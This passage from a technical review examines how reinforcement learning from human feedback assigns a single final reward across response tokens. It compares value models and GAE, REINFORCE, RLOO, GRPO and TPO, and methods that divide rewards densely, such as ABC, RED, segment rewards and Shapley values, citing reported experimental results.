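AI judges also decided most of the win rates in this section, so the results may be circular when a correction moves the labels toward what such a judge prefers. Wang and colleagues checked for this by asking human evaluators to compare some of the same outputs. GPT-4 agreed with the evaluators 91% of the time, and the evaluators agreed with each other 93% of the time. This supports the large gains that Wang and colleagues found on harmful prompts, but a slight bias in the judge could still produce differences of two or three points, such as most of RGPO's gains with DPO.

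## Whether a single reward at the end of a response makes learning unstable

Even a perfectly accurate reward model would give the policy only one number for a whole response. Researchers disagree about whether this makes training slow or unstable. People also use the word "sparse" for different problems, which adds to the confusion.

### Sparse, delayed and noisy rewards

A reward is sparse if most steps earn nothing, delayed if it arrives well after the choices that caused it, and noisy if scoring the same response again could give a different number. A check on the final answer to a math problem is sparse and delayed but has almost no noise. A person who rates a draft sentence by sentence gives a dense reward that may be very noisy. A dense reward can also be delayed, for instance if a wrong assumption in the first sentence doesn't lower the score until the fifth.

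Some researchers also call a reward sparse when few responses earn any reward. If a model fails a problem on every attempt, all its attempts score zero, and there is no difference between them to learn from. Reward models rarely cause this difficulty because they give almost every response a different score. This is presumably why *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes the reward model's single score as "dense".

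### Why one score for many tokens could be a problem

REINFORCE multiplies every token's update by the same number, whether or not that token affected the score. Suppose a response has $T$ tokens that contribute equally and independently to the reward. The variances of their contributions add up, so each token accounts for $1/T$ of the variance in reward, which is 2.5% for a 40-token summary and 0.2% for a 500-token answer. The correlation between one token's contribution and the total reward is $1/\sqrt{T}$. Distinguishing that correlation from chance, at two standard errors from zero, takes about $4T$ responses, or 160 for the summary and 2,000 for the answer.

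Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, prove a related result for the policy's gradient, the direction in which training should move its parameters. The estimate from one response is the reward times a sum with one term per token:

$$\hat{g} = R\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability. Each $g_t$ averages zero given the text before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their average squared sizes add. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and each term's average squared size is at most $C$, the variance of the estimate is at most $CT$.

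This is only an upper limit, but the team also measured the noise in two simulated control tasks where the whole reward came at the final step. When episodes grew 40-fold, from 5 steps to 200, the gradient's variance relative to the squared size of its average rose 41-fold in one task (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold in the other (from 144 to 4,032).

An error in the score also reaches every token. If the reward model overrates a 500-token response by half a point, each token gets half a point too much. Because the error is the same for every token, it can't average out within the response. Independent errors do average out across responses, but this requires more responses. If the errors have the same variance as the combined contributions of all $T$ tokens, each token's share of the total variance falls from $1/T$ to $1/(2T)$, and the number of responses needed doubles.

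More frequent rewards do not necessarily solve the variance problem. Wei and colleagues note that when rewards accumulate over an episode, the standard upper bounds on variance grow with the cube of the episode's length. A single score with a fixed range avoids that growth.

### What a value model is meant to add

Some prompts usually score higher than others, and subtracting a baseline removes the noise this causes. A value model also updates the expected score as the response is generated.

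Suppose the policy writes the student's email in three parts: an apology, a curt excuse and a new deadline. The value model predicts a reward of 1.0 before the email starts, 1.2 after the apology and 0.5 after the excuse. The finished email scores 0.7. The changes are +0.2, −0.7 and +0.2, which suggests that the excuse lowered the score. REINFORCE with a baseline of 1.0 would instead give each part −0.3.

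Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots, sets how far to trust such predictions. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, as RLHF usually does, the advantage at step $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

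Here $s_t$ is the prompt and the text before step $t$, $V$ is the value model's prediction, and $\delta_t$ is the change in expected reward at that step. The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much later changes count. For the email it gives these advantages:

| Part of the email | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.30 |
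| Curt excuse | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.51 | −0.50 |
| New deadline | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the apology's advantage depends on everything written after it. This adds variance, which averages out over many emails because both good and bad excuses follow apologies. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is only the immediate change in predicted reward, which varies much less but is biased if the value model is wrong. Suppose the value model overrates polite openings, and the true expected reward after the apology is 0.9. The apology's advantage should then be −0.1, but at $\lambda = 0$ it stays at +0.2 however many emails the policy writes. At $\lambda = 1$, the mistaken prediction cancels out, and the advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction made before the email began.

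Schulman and colleagues consider bias a worse problem than variance, because more data reduces only variance. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found a matching pattern in robot tasks, where training with lower values of $\lambda$ was faster at first but higher values produced better final policies.

### How value models fail

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is about abilities that a model loses during RLHF, but its appendix also describes repeated failures of PPO. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues. In some runs, the model suddenly began refusing to answer or leaving sentences unfinished, and its reward dropped. With a KL coefficient below 0.05, it collapsed before reaching its best possible reward, a pattern that held across more than 20 runs.

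The value model's loss rose sharply before or at the same time as these collapses, and the team linked the failures to value estimation. Changing the value model's learning rate didn't help much. When the team went back to the policy from three iterations before the collapse, reinitialized the value model and trained it alone for one iteration, the policy reached a much higher reward, but it still tended to collapse after another 10 to 20 iterations.

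This evidence is suggestive, but the rising loss could also be a symptom of the collapse. A policy that starts to write broken sentences earns rewards that its value model has not been trained to predict, so the loss would rise whatever caused the collapse. The restart replaced both the value model and the policy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either one.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar failure more closely. A 32-billion-parameter model was trained on competition math, with rewards from a program that checked the answers. Under ordinary PPO, its responses quickly got shorter and less accurate. The value model had started as a copy of a reward model, which learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The value model's predictions therefore rose as each response got longer, even when nothing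 had improved. GAE adds up these false gains and credits the most to the earliest tokens, so training favored early tokens over later ones and the policy learned to write less.

The other problem was that the final reward hardly reached the early tokens. Its weight in GAE is $\lambda^{T-t}$ for a token $T-t$ steps from the end. At the common setting of 0.95, the weight is 14% at 39 steps, 0.6% at 100 and practically zero at 500. Since PPO normally uses the same $\lambda$ to train the value model, the model learns to predict values for early tokens almost entirely from its own predictions for later ones.

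The team fixed these problems by training the value model on complete rewards before PPO began, and by using $\lambda = 1$ for the value model and a lower value for the policy. On the AIME math competition, ordinary PPO answered 5.6% of questions correctly. Pretraining the value model raised this to 29.4%, and the separate $\lambda$ values raised it to 41.9%. GRPO, which has no value model, reached 35.8%. *VAPO* (2025) describes the same decay, and its method raises $\lambda$ as responses get longer. With $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha T)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the actual reward keeps a weight of about 14% even for the first token of a very long response.

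A stable value model can still miss changes in value within a response. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO's value models do this, although they distinguish good responses from bad ones. Such a model works as a baseline for the whole response, but it would not have detected the drop in value at the student's excuse.

Recent papers differ on the main cause of instability. *EasyPPO* (2026) attributes it to the value model, partly because prompts with widely varying rewards dominate that model's training. Giving those prompts less weight, along with two other changes, kept training stable and improved the best scores by 15% on coding, 2% on math and 9% on search tasks, relative to ordinary PPO. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the instability to the way PPO updates the policy, and reports that it decreases when each update is small and has low variance.

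### Treating the whole response as one action

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF doesn't need most of these techniques. A robot's surroundings react to each movement, sometimes unpredictably, and may supply a reward before the task ends. When a language model writes a token, the text only becomes one token longer, and the reward comes at the end of the response. One can therefore treat the prompt as the only situation and the complete response as a single action without losing any information about the reward.

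A language model has a vast number of possible actions, but Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained and fine-tuned model effectively has few to choose from, because most of the probability at each step falls on a small number of tokens. Earlier reports that REINFORCE was too noisy for language mostly came from experiments on models with random or weak starting points.

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's probabilities to approximate how much each token contributes to the noise. The average contribution is $1 - \sum p^2$, where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. An even choice between two tokens contributes 0.5, while a 99-to-1 choice contributes 0.02. If 450 tokens of a 500-token answer are 99-to-1 choices and the other 50 are even, the total is only about what 68 even choices would produce. The earlier calculation with $T$ therefore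 exaggerates the problem if it counts tokens instead of decisions. Length is also a poor guide to noise, since Li and colleagues found that longer responses to the same prompt had lower totals.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their view by training Llama-7B with PPO on Anthropic's dialogues at four settings of $\lambda$. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ was lowered to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They also found that PPO's clipping applied less than 5% of the time. Turning clipping off did no harm and may have helped slightly.

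They then compared complete methods. GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against the reference summary or the dataset's preferred reply, and the table gives the share of comparisons each policy won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogues, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogues, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Token-by-token policy gradient ($\lambda = 1$, no clipping) | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
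| REINFORCE on the whole response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The paper states that REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%. This range refers to the token-by-token version, which still uses a learned baseline. That version's lead in the published win rates was 2.8 to 20.3 percentage points. REINFORCE applied to the whole response led PPO by 3.1 to 23.3 points.

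Most of the improvement over PPO came from moving to the token-by-token version with $\lambda = 1$, which gained up to 20 points. Treating the whole response as a single action added at most 3 more. These results are strong evidence against relying on a value model's intermediate predictions in this setting. They also show that modeling each token separately brought no benefit, but not that it did much harm.

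The largest gap may partly reflect a failed PPO run, and a better-tuned PPO might have lost by less. With Llama, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for the token-by-token version and 47 for REINFORCE. A collapse in length was also the main symptom of the value-model failure that Yuan and colleagues described.

RLOO training also still worked when the team added random errors to the rewards. Performance fell, but much less than it did for a method that fine-tunes only on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. A random error can easily change which response scores highest, but this affects RLOO less because it learns from all the responses.

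### Baselines from other responses

RLOO improves on plain REINFORCE by using extra samples and a better baseline. Suppose four versions of the student's email score 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. For the best version, the baseline is the average of the other three, $(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.33$, so its advantage is 0.67. Each response's baseline excludes its own score, so subtracting the baseline adds no bias to the gradient estimate.

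GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, here 0.5, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.3. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division.

| Score | RLOO baseline | RLOO advantage | Dr. GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.33 |

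RLOO and Dr. GRPO give advantages that differ only by a constant factor, which is 4/3 for a group of four. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's scores matters more when the scores come from a reward model. If the four emails had scored 0.50, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.44, GRPO would give the same advantages as before, although differences that small may be just reward-model error. Wei and colleagues used Dr. GRPO for their main control results because the division can give uninformative groups too much weight.

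All three methods still give every token in a response the same advantage. If the best email contains a clumsy sentence, training makes that sentence more likely too.

### Longer responses

The responses in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments were short. The context limit was 512 tokens, and the answers from their reinforcement learning methods averaged 62 tokens at most. Zhang gives figures of about 500 tokens for typical early RLHF, about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on AIME problems, and 131,000 over 64 turns in one software-engineering setup.

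With long reasoning, the best setting of $\lambda$ was no longer 1. Yuan and colleagues kept $\lambda = 1$ for the value model and varied it for the policy, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. AIME accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. At 0.99, a change in value 500 tokens later has a weight below 1%, so the policy learned mostly from the value model's predictions and still did better than with the unbiased setting. The comparison is weak, though, because the scores at $\lambda = 1$ may come from the same run as those for training without separate settings. The two sets of scores match on every test except coding.

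Methods without a value model can also become unstable on long responses. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Under GRPO and RLOO, it improved for hundreds of steps, then the size of the gradient surged and performance fell. The team changed only the baseline, giving each token position its own average of the group's rewards. The average gave more weight to responses the model had generated with less certainty. Training then stayed stable, even with 16,000-token responses, and groups of four matched the performance of groups of 32. The reward still came only at the end, so a single final reward doesn't make collapse inevitable.

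The collapses probably had other causes besides high variance. Two existing corrections for differences between the program that generates responses and the one that trains on them also reduced the instability in single-turn math, but failed when the model used tools over several turns.

Wei and colleagues offer an explanation for why value models help in some experiments and hurt in others. They describe a gradient estimate by its noise $\nu$ and by $c$, which measures how closely its average points in the right direction, with 1 being exact. Averaged over $B$ responses, the expected match with the true direction is about

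$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Suppose a method without a value model has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$, while one with a value model has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 128 responses per update, the matches are 0.18 and 0.27, so the value model helps. With 16,384 responses, they are 0.90 and 0.78, and the value model's bias is the larger problem. The two methods are equal at about 4,300 responses.

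The team's training runs mostly followed this pattern. On math problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used 4 or 16 responses. With 1,024 or more responses, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On computer-terminal tasks of up to 65,536 tokens, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048 attempts. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours compared with 342). With 2,048 attempts, GRPO used 18% to 29% less computing time than PPO.

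PPO had an advantage in these comparisons because its value model had access to information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer to a math problem or the tests for a terminal task. No equivalent information exists when the reward depends on something like the tone of an email. The terminal-task results also come from a single training seed.

Developers of reasoning models have mostly chosen the simpler methods. *Unlocking the Critic* describes replacing the value model with a group baseline as the standard recipe, though *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with value models learn more from each sample. All the long-response experiments above used rewards that a program can check. Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments are still a closer match for answers of a few hundred tokens scored by a reward model.

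### When almost every response fails

In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) tested a much harsher kind of sparse reward. A small, untrained transformer had to output 7 to 10 symbols in the right order, choosing between two symbols at each step, and earned a reward only if the whole sequence was correct. The table gives the share of sequences with any mistake after every method had trained on the same number of prompts.

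| Method | 7 symbols | 8 symbols | 9 symbols | 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.0% | 26.3% | 90.6% | Over 95% |
| GRPO | 14.5% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 50.4% |
| Target policy optimization (TPO) | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 7.4% |

When the reward instead counted how many symbols were right, versions of PPO and GRPO both got fewer than 1% of symbols wrong on sequences of length 10. So an all-or-nothing reward at the end can make standard algorithms fail even on very short sequences.

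The difficulty here is getting any success to learn from, which is a separate problem from variance. A model that guesses at random gets 10 symbols right once in 1,024 attempts, and each extra symbol halves its chances, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with length rather than in proportion to it. With eight attempts per prompt, more than 99% of groups contain no success at first. All the scores in such a group are equal, so GRPO's advantages are zero. Ordinary RLHF mostly avoids this problem because a pretrained model usually starts with a much better chance of a good answer, and a reward model can rank bad answers.

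TPO did better with the same kind of reward because it uses the rare successes differently. It standardizes the scores in a group as GRPO does, then calculates a target probability for each response:

$$q_i \propto p_i\, e^{u_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the response's old share of the group's probability and $u_i$ is its standardized score. If the four emails start with equal shares, the targets are 75% for the best, 5% for the worst and 10% for each of the others. Training moves the policy toward these shares and stops pushing once it reaches them. GRPO has no such stopping point, and in Kaddour's tests its gradients stayed large even after its error had leveled off. It was also sensitive to how often training reused each batch. With eight symbols and 32 attempts per prompt, its final error was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two and 1.1% with sixteen, while TPO stayed below 2.3% throughout.

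Kaddour also compared GRPO and TPO on language models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. On grade-school math, both ended at about 85% to 87% accuracy. On a graph-coloring puzzle, GRPO's score with the larger model stayed near zero for 300 steps, while TPO's reached about 0.96. The smaller model learned the puzzle with both methods, scoring about 0.81 with GRPO and 0.96 with TPO. It is unknown whether TPO keeps this advantage in models larger than these. Like GRPO, TPO standardizes scores within each group, so with a reward model it would also amplify tiny, possibly meaningless differences.

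## Dividing the final reward among the parts of a response

Developers can also make the reward dense by dividing the reward model's score among the parts of the response. Suppose the student's email scores 3.0 and has three parts: an apology, a reason and a new deadline. If a method gives them 20%, 50% and 30% of the credit, their rewards are 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9, which add up to the original score.

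PPO bases each update on the reward still to come. With a single reward at the end, that remaining reward is 3.0 at every part. After the division, it is 3.0 at the apology, 2.4 at the reason and 0.9 at the deadline. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose the shares. A bad choice could train the policy toward the wrong goal, so several methods come with a proof that the division does not change the best policy.

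### The shaping theorem

These proofs usually rely on a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. It concerns an extra reward that the policy receives when the text grows from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state of the text. By the theorem, a policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it.

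RLHF normally uses $\gamma = 1$, so the extra rewards over a whole response add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The potentials in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The starting potential depends only on the prompt, which the policy doesn't choose. If all finished responses have the same potential, usually 0, every response to a prompt gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

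This requires the potential to depend only on the text so far. The potential must also be the same for all finished responses, or a poor response could outscore a better one because of its extra reward. The theorem concerns only the best possible policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### Attention Based Credit

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score according to the reward model's attention weights. These weights set how much the model draws on each token when it computes the score. The method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), averages the weights in the last layer and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight of token $t$ and $r$ is the final score, the token's reward is

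$$\hat r_t = b\,\alpha_t\, r + (1-b)\, r\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]$$

The setting $b$ determines how much of the score ABC divides among the tokens, and the rest stays on the last token. The reward model already computes the attention weights, so ABC needs almost no extra computation. But these weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score, and a clumsy sentence in an email with a positive score still gets a positive reward.

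The proof uses the credit assigned so far as the potential, $\Phi = r \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_i$. Adding a token raises this potential by $\alpha_t r$, which is the token's reward, so the theorem seems to apply.

The difficulty is that the unfinished text doesn't determine $r$, the score of the finished response. It would under greedy decoding, where a fixed model always picks the most probable token. During RLHF the policy samples its responses, so the same apology can begin one email that scores 3 and another that scores 1. Chan and colleagues mention that one could average over the possible endings, but ABC divides the score of the one response that the policy sampled. The conclusion about the best policy still holds because the divided rewards add up to the original score for every response, so each policy's average total reward is unchanged.

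When PPO adjusts the probability of a token, it leaves out the rewards on earlier tokens, because a choice normally can't affect rewards that came before it. With ABC, a token can affect those rewards, because they depend on the final score. Suppose an email could end in two ways. With the first ending, the email scores 3.0 and the ending gets 30% of the credit, or 0.9. With the second, it scores 2.0 and the ending gets 60%, or 1.2. The first email is better, but an update that leaves out earlier rewards favors the second ending. Counting every reward would remove this bias, but each token would then be credited with the full score, as if it had never been divided.

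The experiments compared ABC with plain PPO and with an even split, which gives every token the same reward. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Model | Plain PPO | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Reddit summaries | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
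| Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

On film reviews, ABC reached plain PPO's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the difference is within the margin of error. On the dialogues, an AI judge preferred the ABC model's answers 69% of the time. Splitting the reward evenly accounts for 0.66 of the 0.77 points that ABC gained in reward there, so the attention weights contributed little.

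An even split carries no information about which tokens were good, but PPO's $\lambda$ is a likely explanation for its success. At the common setting of 0.95, a reward at the end of a 150-token review reaches the first token with a weight of 0.05%. If the same reward is spread evenly, the first token receives about 13% of it. The team's test of response length fits this explanation. As reviews grew from 20–30 tokens to 140–160, more of the plain PPO runs failed, while all the methods with dense rewards, including the even split, stayed stable. The plain PPO runs that succeeded on long reviews did about as well as those on short ones. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 would have delivered the full reward to the first token, and that setting worked best in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. The team did not search widely for settings that would have stabilized plain PPO.

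### Differences between running scores

A reward model can output a number after every token, although RLHF normally uses only the last one. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use these running scores and reward each token for the change it causes:

$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the running score is 0.5 for the prompt alone, 1.2 after an apology, 0.4 after a curt excuse and 0.7 at the end. The reward for each part is the change in score, so the three rewards are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.3. They add up to 0.2, which is the final score minus the prompt's score. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt.

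RED meets the theorem's conditions because it is equivalent to adding a shaping reward whose potential is the running score for unfinished text and 0 for finished text. A token's reward is also fixed once the policy writes that token, so PPO can ignore earlier rewards. Li and colleagues prove in an appendix that the exact advantages don't change, so any benefit must come from making them easier to estimate.

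The running score acts as a second value model, because PPO with RED computes the same advantages as PPO whose value model adds the running score to its own prediction. RED may therefore have the weakness that Yuan and colleagues found in value models copied from reward models, which tend to give unfinished responses low scores and so overvalue early tokens.

The team tested RED on Nectar, a set of chat prompts with responses ranked by GPT-4, and on Reddit summaries. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred each policy to the supervised starting model, and how often it preferred the starting model.

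| Task and model | Reward: PPO | Reward: ABC | Reward: RED | GPT-4, PPO | GPT-4, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 | 33.5–31.5 | 59.5–20.5 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 38.0–25.5 | 44.5–31.5 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | Not tested | 4.50 | 28.5–22.0 | 33.5–28.5 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 56.5–41.5 | 65.5–32.5 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.99 | 79.0–19.5 | 78.5–21.5 |
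| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | Not tested | 1.67 | 61.5–30.5 | 67.0–23.0 |

RED's reward equaled or exceeded plain PPO's in every row. In GPT-4's judgments, RED's lead over the starting model was clearly larger than plain PPO's in three rows, but within three points of it in the other three. With RLOO in place of PPO, RED added only 0.33 points of reward on Nectar and 0.003 on summaries. ABC did worse than plain PPO in all four comparisons, the opposite of what Chan and colleagues found. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't capture what determines the score.

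RED requires little computation, since one pass of the reward model over the finished text produces all the running scores. However, Zhang (2025), a co-author of the Shapley method described below, warns in the research proposal *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that scores for partial responses can be inaccurate because reward models learn from complete ones.

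### Training a reward model on segments

A reward model can be trained to score parts of a response. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains one on ordinary preference labels. The method starts a new segment wherever the supervised model's next-token prediction is uncertain, since words that complete a phrase are usually easy to predict. The reward model scores each segment, and training fits the average of a response's segment scores to the labels using the Bradley–Terry formula. During PPO, each segment's reward is divided equally among its tokens.

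Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, was trained using rewards at four levels of detail, each with its own reward model. The results were evaluated on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2 with scores adjusted for response length.

| What receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average length in characters (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.9% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
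| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

Segment rewards also gave the best results with two other models. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with segment rewards, 23.8% with token rewards and 21.2% with whole-response rewards.

The gain depended on how the team rescaled the rewards before PPO. A segment's score varies with its position in the response, so the team estimated a separate average and spread for each position. With three simpler treatments, including no rescaling, models trained on segment rewards scored between 17.3% and 20.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.1% for whole-response rewards. The training methods being compared therefore differ in more than segment size.

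The shaping theorem doesn't cover this method, because the segment scores are a new reward and don't divide an existing one. The reward model learns from the average of the segment scores, but PPO maximizes their sum, so the number of segments can affect which response gets the highest total reward.

The team also tried an ordinary reward model as the source of segment rewards. The resulting policy scored 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, below the starting model, and its answers shrank to 691 characters. This supports the warning about partial responses, but it isn't a direct test of RED, which uses the differences between running scores as rewards. The team apparently used the scores themselves. If unfinished text usually scores below the average for finished text, each extra segment lowers the policy's total reward, which would explain the short answers.

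### Shapley values

RED credits each part for the change it makes when it is added in the order of writing. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, average over every possible order instead. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a joint gain fairly. For a part $i$ of a response with $N$ parts, it is

$$\text{SV}_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

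where $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when only the parts in $S$ are present. Suppose an apology alone scores 1.0, a new deadline alone scores 0.5, and the two together score 3.0, with 0 for an empty email. The apology adds 1.0 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so its value is 1.75. The deadline's value is 1.25. The values always add up to the full score, and a part that lowers the score can get a negative one.

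The exact calculation needs a score for every combination of parts, which means 8 scores for three parts and about a million for 20. For longer responses, Cao and colleagues reduce the number by treating phrases or whole sentences as the parts. They also approximate the calculation with the Owen value, which includes or leaves out each distant group of parts as a block.

The reward model still has to score text unlike its training data. SCAR replaces the missing parts of a response with blank spaces, and an email with gaps may be as unlike that data as an unfinished one. Ideally, the policy would fill in the missing parts many times and the method would average the scores.

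Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR doesn't change the best policy. But the value of an early sentence depends on the sentences after it, so SCAR has the same problem as ABC when PPO ignores earlier rewards. In tests on sentiment control, summarization and instruction following, Cao and colleagues report faster learning and higher final rewards than with plain PPO or attention-based rewards.

### Token rewards from DPO

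DPO provides token rewards as a by-product. Its implied score for a response is a sum over tokens, so each token has a term of its own:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In reinforced token optimization, developers train one model with DPO and then use these terms as rewards when they train a policy with PPO. This requires an extra round of training, and both the DPO model and its reference model must process every response. The preference labels directly constrain only the sum of the terms, not how DPO divides it among tokens.

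Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, criticize these rewards because a model can assign a high probability to a bad token, and because dividing by the reference model's probability can produce extreme values. In their example from grade-school math, the DPO rewards were high for line breaks but not for the dollar amounts that determined whether the answer was right.

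Q-RM trains a separate model on preference labels to estimate the worth of each token. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and a 3-billion-parameter policy, PPO with Q-RM raised the share of math problems solved on the first attempt by 5.85 percentage points over PPO with one reward per answer, and by 4.56 points over PPO with a competing token-level reward model. With REINFORCE, the respective gains were 4.70 and 5.73 points. These differences imply that the competing token-level rewards beat a single reward by 1.3 points under PPO but trailed it by 1.0 point under REINFORCE. Token-level rewards therefore helped reliably only when the model that produced them was good.

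### Larger actions

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, leave the reward at the end of the response and reduce the number of steps before it. They group neighboring tokens into macro actions, and PPO calculates one advantage for each group. The policy still generates one token at a time. They tried grouping tokens by grammar and by how predictable they are, but groups of a fixed length worked best. With groups of one token, the method is ordinary PPO, and with one group covering the whole response, it is close to REINFORCE or RLOO.

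Grouping tokens brings the reward closer to the early ones. Dividing 150 tokens into groups of five leaves only 30 steps, so at $\lambda = 0.95$ the first group receives the final reward with a weight of 23%, compared with 0.05% for the first token in ordinary PPO. As with the even split, a higher $\lambda$ may also provide part of this benefit.

The method requires no extra computation. With Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, Chai and colleagues report gains over plain PPO of up to 30% on summaries and code, 18% on dialogue and 8% on question answering. Training also reached plain PPO's reward 1.7 to 2 times as fast. The preference comparisons on summaries, dialogue and question answering used only 50 prompts per task, so a win rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

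### Whether finer rewards amplify noise

Label errors affect all these methods, because dividing a score can't make it more trustworthy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing it very finely makes the problem worse. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and they label whole responses. A reward model trained on such labels has little basis for judging a single token, so token rewards may be mostly error.

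Dividing a score among tokens also divides its error. If the score is half a point too high and a token gets 2% of it, the token's reward is 0.01 too high. Error is a greater problem when a method scores the text so far after each part and uses the change in score as that part's reward, as RED does. Suppose 100 tokens contribute equally and independently to a true score with a variance of 1, and the reward model makes an independent error with a variance of 0.25 each time it scores a text. For a whole response, 80% of the variance in the score comes from the true score. A difference between two scores contains two errors, so only 29% of the variance in a 20-token sentence's reward comes from the tokens' true contribution, and only 2% for a single token.

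That is a worst case, because two texts that differ by one token usually get similar errors, which cancel in the subtraction. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO adds up the rewards from a token onward, and all the errors cancel except those in the final score and in the running score just before that token.

Inconsistent labels can also leave the reward model with lasting mistakes, such as overrating a stock phrase. Dividing the reward precisely puts the undeserved part on that phrase, so the policy may learn to repeat it sooner. Chan and colleagues say that ABC could worsen overoptimization this way. They saw no sign of it, but did not study it fully.

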